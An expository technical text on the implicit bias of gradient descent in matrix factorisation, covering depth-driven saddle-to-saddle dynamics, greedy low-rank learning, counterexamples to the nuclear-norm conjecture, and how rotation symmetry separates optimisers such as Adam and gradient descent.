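Balance determines how fast a singular value grows. Consider a single direction, with σ = uv and u² − v² = c, and let g be the component of −R in that direction. Then

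dσ/dt = g(u² + v²) = g·√(4σ² + c²).

If c = 0, σ grows at rate 2σg, as before. If c is much larger than the final σ, the rate barely depends on σ, as in the kernel regime. Singular values are therefore not learned one after another if one factor starts large, even if the other starts near zero.

*Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) traces exact solutions from balanced starts to Fukumizu (1998), and notes that a random Gaussian start is not balanced. But if both factors start small, the conserved difference is on the order of their initial size squared, which becomes negligible once they have grown. For products of more than two factors, *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (2026) cites a 2018 proof that the flow conserves the corresponding difference for every pair of neighbouring factors.

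### Why depth widens the gaps

Now let X be a product of N matrices. If they are balanced, each contributes σ^(1/N) to a singular value σ of X. Changing one factor by a small amount δ changes σ by σ^(1 − 1/N)·δ, and by the chain rule the gradient for that factor contains the same power of σ. Multiplying the two and adding up the contributions of N factors gives

dσᵣ/dt = N·σᵣ^(2 − 2/N)·gᵣ, where gᵣ = −⟨R, pᵣqᵣᵀ⟩

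and pᵣ and qᵣ are the singular vectors that belong to σᵣ. Arora and colleagues prove this for balanced factors and any analytic loss, including matrix completion, and it holds even while the singular vectors are turning. For N = 1 the factor in front of gᵣ is 1, for N = 2 it is 2σᵣ, and as N grows the power of σᵣ approaches 2.

The singular vectors of X tend to align with those of the gradient. Arora and colleagues show that when N is at least 2, the vectors can be stationary only if they diagonalise R. In their matrix completion experiments, on a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 and on MovieLens ratings, the two sets of vectors were closely aligned while the singular values were changing. With three factors, the singular values stayed near zero for longer and then rose more sharply than with two.

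The fully observed example shows how much the separation increases with depth, again with targets 4 and 1 and a start of 10⁻⁶.

| Factors N | Times at half size | Second value when the first is at half size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 and 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.9 and 6.9 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 24.9 and 99.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

With two factors, early growth is exponential. While the first value rises from α to its final size, the second rises to roughly α^(1 − μ₂/μ₁), so the separation is weak if μ₂ is close to μ₁. With three or more factors, growth is faster than exponential. As long as gᵣ is close to its initial value μᵣ, the law gives

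σᵣ^(−(1 − 2/N)) = α^(−(1 − 2/N)) − (N − 2)·μᵣ·t.

The right-hand side reaches zero first for μ₁, which is when the first singular value rises suddenly. By then the second has grown only by a factor of (1 − μ₂/μ₁)^(−N/(N − 2)). In the example this factor is 64/27, or about 2.4, however small α is.

With three or more factors, the first singular value rises after a time proportional to α^(−(1 − 2/N)), rather than log(1/α) as with two. For example, with three factors, making α 1,000 times smaller makes the wait ten times longer. The wait is longer because the saddle at zero is flatter. The loss near zero changes only at third order or higher in the factors, so no direction has negative curvature there.

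Depth has the same effect when the data do not determine X. In the earlier problem with a single measurement, p + 2q = 1, the two-factor flow from 10⁻⁴ ends with p ≈ 0.007. With three factors and the same starting X, it ends with p ≈ 0.0007, about ten times closer to the rank-one solution.

### Greedy Low-Rank Learning

With incomplete data, R depends on all the singular values at once, so the equations no longer separate. Li and colleagues describe the path with an algorithm called Greedy Low-Rank Learning, which starts from X = 0 and a matrix U with no columns, then repeats three steps.

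1. Test for optimality. Compute R at the current X. If −R has no positive eigenvalue, stop.
2. Otherwise add a column √ε·u to U, where u is the unit eigenvector of −R with the largest eigenvalue and ε is very small.
3. Run gradient descent on all columns of U until it reaches a stationary point.

The test works because the loss L is convex in X. At a stationary point X̄, RU = 0, so ⟨R, X̄⟩ = 0. Convexity then gives L(X) ≥ L(X̄) + ⟨R, X⟩ for every X. If −R has no positive eigenvalue, ⟨R, X⟩ cannot be negative for a positive semidefinite X, so no such X has a lower loss. If −R has a positive eigenvalue λ, adding the new column lowers the loss by about ελ, and no other column of that length lowers it more.

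For the target diag(4, 1), −R is diag(4, 1) when X = 0, so the first column points along the first axis and training takes X to diag(4, 0). −R is then diag(0, 1), so the test fails and the algorithm adds a column along the second axis. When X reaches diag(4, 1), −R is zero and the algorithm stops. In the completion problem with z missing, the algorithm stops after one column, with z = 4.

Rank-1 Matrix Pursuit, an older method for matrix completion, also adds one direction at a time, but it keeps earlier directions fixed and refits only their coefficients. Greedy Low-Rank Learning can change the earlier directions too. It recovered low-rank matrices better in Li and colleagues' experiments, though it can take more computation.

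### When gradient flow follows the algorithm

Gradient flow implicitly repeats the algorithm's steps. Near a saddle X̄, R is almost constant, and the small components of U in directions missing from X̄ follow dU/dt = −RU. This is power iteration again, now on −R at X̄, so the direction that grows fastest is that of the algorithm's next column.

For the first phase, Li and colleagues prove this under two conditions. The largest eigenvalue μ₁ of −R at zero must be positive and larger than the second, μ₂, and a fixed share of the initialisation must stay along the top eigenvector as the initialisation shrinks to zero. Scaling any full-rank matrix down to zero satisfies the second condition. The flow then converges to the path of Greedy Low-Rank Learning, if one shifts time to allow for the longer wait at zero. At any fixed shifted time, the distance between them is at most a constant times the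 size of the initialisation raised to the power (μ₁ − μ₂)/(3μ₁ − μ₂). For eigenvalues 4 and 1 this power is 3/11, so making the initialisation 10,000 times smaller tightens the bound only by a factor of about 12.

If the loss is analytic, the path is bounded and the first phase ends at a rank-one global minimum, gradient flow also converges to that minimum as the initialisation shrinks towards zero. Li and colleagues used this case to build a counterexample to the nuclear-norm conjecture.

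The theorem for later phases also assumes that the saddle is a local minimum among matrices of the same or lower rank, that −R has a unique largest eigenvalue there, and that the flow arrives near the saddle with a large enough component along the corresponding eigenvector. Li and colleagues expect these conditions to hold for typical problems but do not prove that they do, so the equivalence over a whole run is conditional on them.

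More complete results exist for special cases. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) credits Jin and co-workers (2023) with tracking every phase of matrix sensing up to the target rank. For diagonal linear networks, *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) extends a 2023 proof of saddle-to-saddle dynamics to deep networks with generic starting directions, where the limit minimises a modified ℓ₁ norm.

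Li and colleagues also compared the two paths numerically, on a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 with 30% of its entries observed. Across 20 random starts at each scale, gradient descent's path moved closer to the algorithm's as the scale shrank.

### Three or more factors

The deep version of the algorithm enlarges every factor when it raises the rank. It gives the two outer factors a small multiple of the top eigenvector and each inner factor a small new diagonal entry. Li and colleagues prove only that gradient flow follows this version in the first phase when it starts from αI. As before, the top eigenvalue of −R at zero must be positive and unique, but it must now also be the largest in absolute value.

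At any fixed time in that phase, all eigenvalues after the first are at most of order α. If a rank-one solution exists, the flow passes within order α of it under a further regularity condition. This matters most when the target eigenvalues are close. If the targets are 4 and 3 and both eigenvalues start at 10⁻⁶, then when the first reaches half its target, the second is at 0.09 with two factors but only 6 × 10⁻⁵ with three.

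With two factors, the error left by one phase also grows in the next. Li and colleagues conjecture that with three or more factors, each phase only multiplies this error by a constant, and their experiments on the rank-3 matrix support this. They expect little benefit from using more than three factors, because the error with three is already of order α.

### Mini-batches

Mini-batch noise seems to change the timing of the phases more than their order. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, model it by adding random fluctuations to the flow. For balanced, aligned factors and noiseless labels, the variance of the fluctuations in a singular value σ with target μ is proportional to

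(μ − σ)²·σ^(4 − 4/N).

The fluctuations are therefore small near zero and near the target. With two factors, they are largest when the singular value is half its target. In experiments with a six-layer linear network, stochastic gradient descent learned five singular values in the same order as full-batch gradient descent, but more slowly.

This is compatible with the earlier finding that noise makes diagonal networks sparser. Corlouer and colleagues draw fresh examples at every step, so the data completely determine the target and there is no other solution that noise could steer training towards.

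### A perturbed target

Real targets rarely have exactly low rank. In *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*, Wang and Chou (2026) add a symmetric noise matrix E to a fully observed target and train on the sum, initialising every factor at αI. The noise shifts each eigenvalue of the target by at most the spectral norm ‖E‖, so gradient descent still learns the eigenvalues in separate phases if ‖E‖ is small compared with the gaps between them.

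Their bound uses the effective rank, defined here as the nuclear norm divided by the spectral norm. During the rank-k phase, the effective rank of the learned matrix differs from that of the best rank-k approximation of the clean target by at most 2k‖E‖/μ₁, plus a term that a small enough initialisation makes arbitrarily small. For eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1, the clean rank-two approximation has effective rank 1.5, and noise of norm 0.5 contributes at most 0.2 to the difference in the rank-two phase.

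Wang and Chou tested these eigenvalues on a 20 × 20 matrix with two factors, both started at 0.01·I. With a step size of 0.005, the phases of rank one, two and three were clearly visible. By the logistic formula, the three eigenvalues reach half their target values after about 120, 220 and 920 steps. With a step size of 0.1, the plateaus disappeared. Wang and Chou note that this step size violates their conditions, but the conditions are only sufficient, so violating them need not remove the plateaus. A more direct reason is that 0.1 is exactly the stability limit under their update for the largest eigenvalue, 10, which therefore keeps oscillating around its target and settles very slowly.

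Larger noise ended the rank-two phase earlier. This phase lasts until the third eigenvalue of the learned matrix rises, and noise causes the largest relative changes in the target's small eigenvalues. For instance, if noise raises the target's third eigenvalue from 1 to 1.2, the learned eigenvalue reaches half its final size after about 780 steps instead of 920.

The result guarantees robustness to noise in the intermediate phases, but not at the end point. One of the printed theorems gives the limit as the positive part of the clean matrix, but the update converges to the positive part of the noisy matrix. Noise also turns some zero eigenvalues into small positive ones, which gradient descent eventually fits. In this experiment, gradient descent would take about 7,000 steps to fit half of a noise eigenvalue of 0.1, so stopping after 2,000 steps would keep the three true components and leave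 out almost all of that noise.

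## Tests and counterexamples of the nuclear-norm conjecture

Gradient descent on the factors learns the large singular values first, which favours low-rank matrices, and these often have a low nuclear norm too. Many experiments and proofs that seem to support the nuclear-norm conjecture concern problems where the same matrix minimises both rank and nuclear norm. When no matrix minimises both, gradient descent tends to find one with a lower rank and a higher nuclear norm. One such problem disproves the conjecture, but there are also counterexamples to the alternative claim that gradient descent minimises rank.

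### Recovery under restricted isometry

The strongest support comes from matrix sensing with many random measurements. Measurement matrices A₁, …, Aₘ satisfy the restricted isometry property of rank k with constant δ if every matrix Z of rank at most k obeys

(1 − δ)‖Z‖² ≤ (1/m)·Σᵢ⟨Aᵢ, Z⟩² ≤ (1 + δ)‖Z‖²,

in Frobenius norm. The measurements then nearly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. Random Gaussian measurements of n × n matrices have this property with high probability once m is at least of order nk/δ².

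Li, Ma and Zhang (2017), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*, proved that gradient descent on a square U recovers a positive semidefinite matrix of low rank r. It starts from α times an orthogonal matrix and takes steps of finite size, and the squared error of the result is at most proportional to α. The proof requires (1/m)·Σᵢ⟨Aᵢ, Z⟩Aᵢ to behave much like Z when Z has low rank. As long as UUᵀ stays close to low rank, gradient descent then moves almost as it would if the whole target matrix were observed. A small α keeps UUᵀ close to low rank for long enough to recover the target.

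Stöger and Soltanolkotabi (2021), in *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning*, extended the result to random starts and to any number of columns above r. Their error bound shrinks like α^(21/16), so making α ten times smaller makes the bound about 20 times smaller. The number of iterations grows only logarithmically as α shrinks. Extra columns shorten the initial phase, in which gradient descent resembles power iteration, because a wider random start is better aligned with the leading directions.

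Li, Ma and Zhang describe their theorem as resolving the conjecture under restricted isometry. It does confirm the prediction there, at least for a period of training that lengthens as α shrinks, whereas the conjecture lets training run forever before α shrinks. But problems with restricted isometry cannot show whether gradient descent is biased towards low rank or low nuclear norm. If two matrices of rank at most r gave the same measurements, their difference would have rank at most 2r and all its measurements would be zero. Restricted isometry of rank 2r allows this only if the difference is zero, so only one matrix of rank r or less fits the data. With δ as small as these theorems require, that matrix also has the lowest nuclear norm of any that fits, as Li, Ma and Zhang point out.

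Matrix completion satisfies the condition only if every entry is observed. A matrix with a 1 in an unobserved position and zeros elsewhere has rank one, but all its measurements are zero.

### Completion with few observed entries

Arora and colleagues therefore studied completion problems with too few observed entries for nuclear-norm minimisation to recover the target. The targets were random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 or 10. They fitted products of two, three or four square factors by gradient descent, with random initial entries of standard deviation 10⁻³ and a step size of 10⁻³.

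To measure rank continuously, they used an effective rank based on entropy:

exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the nuclear norm.

It is 1 for a rank-one matrix, 2 for two equal singular values and about 1.75 for singular values 3 and 1. (The ratio of nuclear to spectral norm used for perturbed targets is a different measure.)

With many observed entries, gradient descent recovered the target at every depth, and the target was also the minimum-nuclear-norm solution. With few observed entries, it found matrices with a higher nuclear norm, a lower effective rank and a smaller reconstruction error than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution. This effect was stronger with three factors than with two, and adding a fourth made no visible difference.

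The gap in Gunasekar and colleagues' experiments is unlikely to be due to too large an initialisation, one of the explanations they considered. When Arora and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the initialisation by 2 and by 4, the two-factor solutions moved further towards low rank. Smaller step sizes made no noticeable difference, and neither did smaller initialisations with three or four factors.

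### Why Schatten quasi-norms do not explain depth

The conjecture could be modified by letting the norm depend on the depth of the factorisation. The natural candidates are the Schatten quasi-norms with 0 < p < 1. Minimising one of these is equivalent to minimising Σᵢ σᵢᵖ, where the σᵢ are the singular values. This sum equals the nuclear norm at p = 1 and approaches the rank as p approaches zero. Deeper products might correspond to smaller p.

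The theorem for commuting measurements contradicts this, because it holds at every depth. With N ≥ 3 factors that all start at αI, the product keeps the shared eigenvectors of the measurements, and its eigenvalues have the form

σₖ = αᴺ·(1 − νₖ)^(−N/(N − 2)),

where νₖ is the matching eigenvalue of some combination Σᵢ νᵢAᵢ. Since σₖ stays positive and finite, νₖ is below 1. As α shrinks, σₖ can stay away from zero only if νₖ tends to 1. These are the same optimality conditions as for two factors, so the limit again has the lowest nuclear norm. Depth changes the exponent but not the conditions.

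Arora and colleagues then gave an example in which the limit is not even a local minimum of Σᵢ σᵢᵖ for any p < 1. The matrices are 3 × 3, and the constraints are X₁₁ = X₂₂ and X₁₁ = X₃₃ + 1. The flow started at αI converges to a matrix that approaches diag(1, 1, 0) as α shrinks to 0. No constraint involves X₁₂ or X₂₁, so changing both from 0 to any ε between 0 and 1 still fits the data. This changes the singular values from 1, 1, 0 to 1 + ε, 1 − ε, 0, which lowers the sum.

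| ε | Non-zero eigenvalues | Nuclear norm | Σᵢ σᵢᵖ for p = ½ | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 2 | 1.93 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |

Any change in this direction lowers the quasi-norm without changing the nuclear norm, yet the flow stops at ε = 0. Therefore, no Schatten quasi-norm with p < 1 can describe the limit in general. In the completion experiments, the solutions did not minimise the nuclear norm either, so Arora and colleagues conjectured that no single norm or quasi-norm describes the limit for all problems.

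### A problem that drives every norm to infinity

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, proved this with a 2 × 2 completion problem. The off-diagonal entries are both 1, the bottom-right entry is 0, and the top-left entry w is unobserved. Every solution has the form

rows (w, 1) and (1, 0),

so its determinant is −1, whatever w is.

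Suppose the product of the factors starts with a positive determinant, as happens with probability one half for many common random initialisations. Under gradient flow from balanced factors, each singular value moves at a rate that vanishes as the value approaches zero. A positive singular value therefore cannot reach zero in finite time, and the determinant cannot change sign. Throughout training,

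X₁₁·X₂₂ > X₁₂·X₂₁.

As the flow fits the data, the right-hand side tends to 1 and X₂₂ tends to 0, so X₁₁ must grow without bound. Let e be the square root of the sum of squared errors. Then X₁₂ and X₂₁ are at least 1 − e, and X₂₂ is at most e, so X₁₁ is at least (1 − e)²/e, which exceeds 98 at e = 0.01.

Any norm of X grows at least in proportion to |X₁₁| once this entry is large, so all norms go to infinity together. The two singular values of an exact solution multiply to 1, so the second shrinks as the first grows.

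| Free entry w | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | **2.00** | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.62, 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.1, 0.10 | 10.2 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01, 0.01 | 100.02 | **1.001** |

The norm is smallest at w = 0, whereas lowering the effective rank requires making w as large as possible. No exact solution has rank one, but the flow approaches the set of rank-one matrices as it diverges.

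The divergence is slow. When there are two factors and the initialisation is a small multiple of the identity, X₁₁ eventually grows like (6t)^(1/3), so it reaches 100 only at t ≈ 170,000. In Razin and Cohen's experiments with finite steps, runs at each depth first followed a common curve, along which the free entry rose as the loss fell. Each run later left the curve, but greater depth, balanced factors and a smaller initialisation or step size kept it there longer.

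### Why the diverging example does not refute the conjecture

Razin and Cohen acknowledge that their result does not formally refute the conjecture. The conjecture applies only if the flow has a limit that fits every measurement, and here the flow has no finite limit. The symmetric version X = UUᵀ cannot fit the data exactly, because a positive semidefinite matrix never has a negative determinant.

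They also analyse a perturbed problem in which the bottom-right entry is a small number instead of 0, so that a finite limit is possible. If this entry is 0.01, solutions with a non-negative determinant need w ≥ 100 and have a nuclear norm of at least 100.01, but the minimum over all solutions is 2, at w = 0.01. This gap counts against norm minimisation over all matrices.

But the original conjecture compares only positive semidefinite matrices. Among these, and among all solutions with a non-negative determinant, w = 100 gives both the lowest nuclear norm and the lowest rank. The perturbed problem therefore shows that the sign of the starting determinant can keep the flow away from low-norm solutions, but not whether the flow tends towards low norm or low rank among the solutions it can reach. A direct refutation requires a low-norm solution whose determinant has the same sign as the starting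 determinant.

### A direct counterexample

Li and colleagues, who proposed Greedy Low-Rank Learning, found such a problem among symmetric 4 × 4 matrices. The observed entries are

X₁₃ = 1, X₁₄ = R and X₂₃ = R,

together with their mirror images, for some R > 1. The diagonal and the other entries are free.

The lowest nuclear norm of any positive semidefinite X that fits is 4R. Since vᵀXv ≥ 0 for every vector v, taking v = (1, 0, 0, −1) gives X₁₁ + X₄₄ ≥ 2X₁₄ = 2R, and v = (0, 1, −1, 0) gives X₂₂ + X₃₃ ≥ 2R. The trace, which equals the nuclear norm for positive semidefinite matrices, is therefore at least 4R. The matrix with rows (R, 1, 1, R), (1, R, R, 1), (1, R, R, 1) and (R, 1, 1, R) attains this bound and has rank 2.

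The data also have a rank-one solution, vvᵀ with v = (1, R, 1, R). Its trace is 2R² + 2, which exceeds 4R by 2(R − 1)².

| | Diagonal | Rank | Nuclear norm | At R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest nuclear norm | R, R, R, R | 2 | 4R | **400** |
| Limit of gradient flow | 1, R², 1, R² | **1** | 2R² + 2 | 20,002 |

A flow from near zero first grows along the top eigenvector of the negative gradient at zero. Here the negative gradient is the matrix of observed entries, with zeros elsewhere. Its largest eigenvalue is positive and unique, and the eigenvector has the form (x, y, x, y). Because the data are symmetric, the rank-one path keeps this form. The only stationary points of this form are zero and ±v, where v = (1, R, 1, R), and ±v fit the data because they satisfy x² = 1 and xy = R. The path stays bounded and its loss remains below the loss at zero, so it must end at v or −v, both of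 which give vvᵀ.

Since vvᵀ fits the data exactly, the theorem about the first phase applies to the whole run. From any full-rank start, the end point of gradient flow tends to vvᵀ as the start shrinks to zero. The limit exists and fits every measurement, so the example meets every condition of the conjecture. But at R = 100 the limit's nuclear norm is 50 times the minimum, which contradicts the conjecture's conclusion.

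### Does gradient descent minimise rank?

Razin and Cohen, as well as Li and colleagues, suggest that low rank describes the implicit regularisation better than low nuclear norm does. For matrix sensing and completion, this claim has been proved in two main settings. Under restricted isometry, gradient descent approximately recovers the only solution of the target's rank. Without restricted isometry, the proof covers problems like the counterexample above, where the greedy algorithm stops after one phase. Results for later phases are still conditional.

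Experiments by Li and colleagues support the claim beyond rank one. On a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 with about a quarter of its entries observed, gradient descent from a small initialisation reached a lower test error than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution, and the greedy algorithm fully recovered the matrix.

In experiments, gradient descent also tends towards low rank when factorising tensors, which are arrays with more than two indices. Razin and Cohen wrote a tensor as a sum of outer products of vectors, with enough terms to express any tensor of the given size. A tensor's rank is the smallest number of terms needed. They ran gradient descent on partly observed rank-one tensors of size 8 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 8 × 8 × 8. It tended to find low-rank tensors and reconstruct the target accurately, more so when the initial values were smaller. Milanesi, Kadri and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Regularization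 in Deep Tensor Factorization*, report the same tendency for the Tucker and tensor-train factorisations, each of which has its own definition of rank. These experiments show that the tendency is common, but not that gradient descent always finds the lowest rank.

Gradient flow cannot be expected to always find the lowest-rank solution, since doing so is computationally hard in the worst case, as Razin and Cohen note. It fails, for example, on the 3 × 3 problem that ruled out the Schatten quasi-norms. The measurement matrices there are diagonal, so the flow dU/dt = −RU rescales the rows of U without changing their directions. In the limit of small initialisation, the first two rows end with length 1 and the third vanishes. X₁₂ is then the cosine of the initial angle between the first two rows. A rank-one solution would need these rows to be parallel, which a full-rank initialisation rules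 out. In this limit, gradient flow therefore ends at rank 2 from every full-rank initialisation, although a rank-one solution with the same nuclear norm exists.

The greedy algorithm also misses the rank-one solution. The negative gradient at zero is diag(1, 0, −1), so the first column of U points along the first axis, and training takes X to diag(½, 0, 0). The second column points along the second axis, and the algorithm stops at diag(1, 1, 0). A single column along (1, 1, 0) would have fitted the data, but it reduces the loss less at the first step. The example is special in that no measurement involves X₁₂, and the saddle at diag(½, 0, 0) violates a condition of the theorem about later phases. Still, the example shows that the low-rank claim needs such conditions.

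### What larger starts do

The counterexample also depends far more on the size of the initialisation than is apparent from its statement. At R = 100, the two largest growth rates near zero are about 100.5 and 99.5, so X would have to start at around 10⁻²⁰⁰ for the first direction to become 100 times as large as the second before X reaches its final scale.

Even that would not be enough, because when the rank-one matrix first fits the entries equal to R, its entry X₁₃ is close to 100 instead of 1. A second column along (1, 0, −1, 0) would reduce this error, so any remaining component in that direction grows again while the rank-one matrix slowly adjusts. From an initialisation of ordinary size, the two leading directions grow almost together. Their sum is close to the minimum-nuclear-norm matrix, so in practice the flow should end near the solution the conjecture predicts.

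A smaller R makes the conflict easier to observe. At R = 2, the growth rates are 2.56 and 1.56, and the two nuclear norms are 10 and 8. The conflict is modest, but it should appear at starting sizes that a computer can handle.

Depth also relaxes the need for a small initialisation, as it did for diagonal networks. On the 20 × 20 problem, Li and colleagues found that deeper products favoured low rank when initialised at about 10⁻³, while products of two factors needed a far smaller initialisation.

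Both descriptions fail when the initialisation is large enough for the kernel regime. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi note that the initialisations kernel-regime theory requires are too large for gradient descent to recover the low-rank target, even approximately.

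## Why Adam and gradient descent recover different matrices

Gradient descent on the factors of a matrix tends to reach a low-rank matrix when it starts near zero. Adam on the same factors usually reaches a higher-rank one. One difference is that Adam's steps depend on the coordinate system used for the factors, although the loss does not. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, derives a test for this dependence and estimates how much of the difference in rank it explains.

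### A rotation that leaves the loss unchanged

Let W = UVᵀ, where U and V have k columns each, and let Q be an orthogonal k × k matrix. Rotating both factors by Q does not change their product:

(UQ)(VQ)ᵀ = UQQᵀVᵀ = UVᵀ.

The loss and its gradient R with respect to W therefore stay the same. The gradients for the factors, RV and RᵀU, become RVQ and RᵀUQ, so they rotate with the factors. If one run of gradient descent starts at (U, V) and another at (UQ, VQ), then at every step their factors differ by the rotation Q and their products are equal. An optimiser with this property respects the rotation symmetry.

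Adam squares every entry of the gradient, and squaring does not commute with rotation. Let Q be the 45-degree rotation with rows (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. Q turns the gradient row (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71), whose squared entries are (0.5, 0.5). Squaring before rotating gives (0.71, 0.71).

This can change the solution. In the earlier problem with a single measurement, A has rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), and W fits the measurement if its eigenvalues, p along (1, −1) and q along (1, 1), satisfy p + 2q = 1. The starting points U = V = 0.01·I and U = V = 0.01·Q have the same product. We can compare them under sign descent, which matches Adam's first step when ε is negligible. From 0.01·I, every entry of the negative gradient is positive, so all entries of U and V grow equally and W grows only along (1, 1). From 0.01·Q, the negative gradient has the same signs as Q, so U and V remain multiples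 of Q and W remains a multiple of the identity.

| Method | Start | p | q | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 0.01·I or 0.01·Q | 0.007 | 0.496 | 0.504 |
| Sign descent | 0.01·I | 0.0001 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Sign descent | 0.01·Q | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

Sign descent reaches an almost rank-one matrix from one start and a full-rank matrix from the other, although both starts represent the same W.

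If a rotation only reorders the columns or flips their signs, Adam's updates rotate in the same way. Mohammadigohari and Camps-Valls (2026) prove in *Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* that no other orthogonal change of coordinates has this property for every sequence of gradients. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Struggle with Large Convolution Kernels* (2026) shows that Adam's dependence on the coordinates fades when gradients are far below ε and Adam acts like gradient descent.

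### The symmetry test

Suppose a rule computes its update Φ(G) only from the current gradient G of one factor. It respects the symmetry if Φ(GQ) = Φ(G)Q for every orthogonal Q. Singh shows, following a 2021 result by Villar and co-workers, that this holds exactly when

Φ(G) = H(GGᵀ)G

for some matrix-valued function H. The entries of GGᵀ are the inner products between the rows of G, which a rotation preserves.

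Any rule of this form passes, because (GQ)(GQ)ᵀ = GGᵀ. Conversely, if Φ passes, any reflection that leaves G unchanged must also leave Φ(G) unchanged. One such reflection keeps every row of G in place and flips all directions perpendicular to the rows. The rows of Φ(G) are therefore linear combinations of the rows of G, so Φ(G) = HG for some matrix H. Two gradients with the same GGᵀ differ only by a rotation, so the same H works for both.

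For gradient descent, H is a multiple of the identity. For Muon without momentum, it is (GGᵀ)^(−1/2), restricted to directions where G is non-zero. Each Newton–Schulz iteration also has the required form, so Muon passes the test however many iterations it uses.

A rule that applies the same function φ to every entry commutes with rotations only if φ is linear. Rotating the row (x, 0) by an angle θ gives the condition φ(x cos θ) = φ(x) cos θ, which no nonlinear function satisfies for all x and θ.

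Most optimisers also remember past gradients. They respect the symmetry if what they remember rotates in a compatible way.

| Optimiser | Treatment of the gradient | Respects the symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, with or without momentum | Adds up past gradients with fixed weights | Yes |
| Scalar-Adam | Divides all entries by one shared running scale | Yes |
| Muon | Makes the singular values of an averaged gradient roughly equal | Yes |
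| Shampoo | Multiplies on both sides by inverse roots of accumulated GGᵀ and GᵀG | Yes |
| Adam, RMSProp | Divide each entry by its own running scale | No |
| Signum, Lion | Take the sign of each entry of an averaged gradient | No |
| Adafactor | Estimates each entry's scale from row and column sums of squares | No |

Shampoo's update rotates with the factors because rotating them by Q turns GᵀG into QᵀGᵀGQ. Adafactor's update does not, because a rotation preserves the row sums of squared gradient entries but not the column sums.

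Steepest descent respects the symmetry if its norm satisfies ‖MQ‖ = ‖M‖ for every matrix M and every orthogonal Q, provided that the method breaks any ties consistently. The Frobenius and spectral norms satisfy this equation, but the ℓ∞ norm, whose margin Adam maximises on separable data, does not.

Scalar-Adam is the most useful comparison for Adam because it is also adaptive but scales the whole gradient by a single number. In continuous time, dividing the gradient by a positive number a(t) changes how fast the parameters move along the gradient flow path, but not the path itself. Results about the limit of gradient flow therefore also apply to this rescaled flow, as long as a(t) does not grow so fast that training stalls partway. The proof does not cover the running averages that scalar-Adam uses, so Singh tests the agreement numerically.

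### Nine optimisers on one sensing problem

Singh planted a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 and took 462 random Gaussian measurements, twice the matrix's 231 degrees of freedom. The factors were also 40 × 40, with initial entries of standard deviation 10⁻³. Singh trained them with nine optimisers, using three random seeds for each, until the training loss fell below 10⁻⁷. The recovery error is the Frobenius distance between the recovered and planted matrices, divided by the planted matrix's norm.

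| Optimiser | Respects the symmetry | Mean recovery error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Yes | 0.000 | 2.95 |
| Gradient descent | Yes | 0.131 | 4.51 |
| Scalar-Adam | Yes | 0.201 | 5.43 |
| Shampoo | Yes | 0.286 | 6.95 |
| Lion | No | 0.425 | 10.58 |
| Signum | No | 0.445 | 7.83 |
| RMSProp | No | 0.527 | 12.80 |
| Adafactor | No | 0.543 | 10.72 |
| Adam | No | 0.573 | 14.37 |

Every run of a symmetric optimiser had a lower error than every run of a coordinate-wise one. The worst symmetric run had an error of 0.313, and the best coordinate-wise run had an error of 0.337.

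The clean separation between the optimisers appears when each uses the learning rate that gave it the lowest recovery error, which one could not choose without knowing the planted matrix. The choice hardly matters for Adam, whose error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 over a hundredfold range of rates. But gradient descent's error rose to 0.437 at the largest rate that did not diverge, and Muon's was 0.915 at its smallest rate.

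Singh repeated the experiment on matrices from 64 × 64 to 256 × 256, with ten seeds and 40,000 steps. Gradient descent, scalar-Adam and Muon had lower mean errors than Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor at every size. At 256 × 256, scalar-Adam's error was 0.548 and Adam's was 0.741.

Shampoo and signum did not follow the pattern. Shampoo, with a fixed and untuned damping constant, did worse than Adam at four of the five sizes. Signum recovered the planted matrix almost exactly at all five, seemingly because of the longer training. Its error on the 40 × 40 problem fell from 0.445 to 0.054 and then to zero as Singh extended the learning rate decay from 20,000 to 40,000 and 60,000 steps. This recovery also required a high initial learning rate and a target of exactly low rank. When 1% of the target's energy lay outside the top three singular directions, signum's error was 0.290, still much closer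 to gradient descent's 0.214 than to Adam's 0.555 in a similar test.

### Separating the symmetry from the step sizes

Scalar-Adam differs from Adam in two ways: it respects the symmetry, and it gives every entry the same step size relative to its averaged gradient. To see how the error changes between the two, Singh interpolated between their denominators. If v is an entry's running average of squared gradients and s² is the mean of v over both factors, the interpolated method divides that entry's step by

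(√v)ᵖ·s^(1−p),

apart from the usual small constants. Setting p = 1 gives Adam and p = 0 gives scalar-Adam. As p fell from 1 to 0, the error fell steadily, from 0.570 through 0.459, 0.348 and 0.260 to 0.201. (Adam's error differs slightly from the table because the experiments used different grids of learning rates.) Every p above zero breaks the symmetry, so the steady improvement suggests that the degree of inequality between step sizes matters too.

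A second intervention averages v over each row of a factor. This restores the rotational symmetry, because a rotation preserves the length of each row of the gradient. It also keeps some of the inequality in scale, because each row still has its own.

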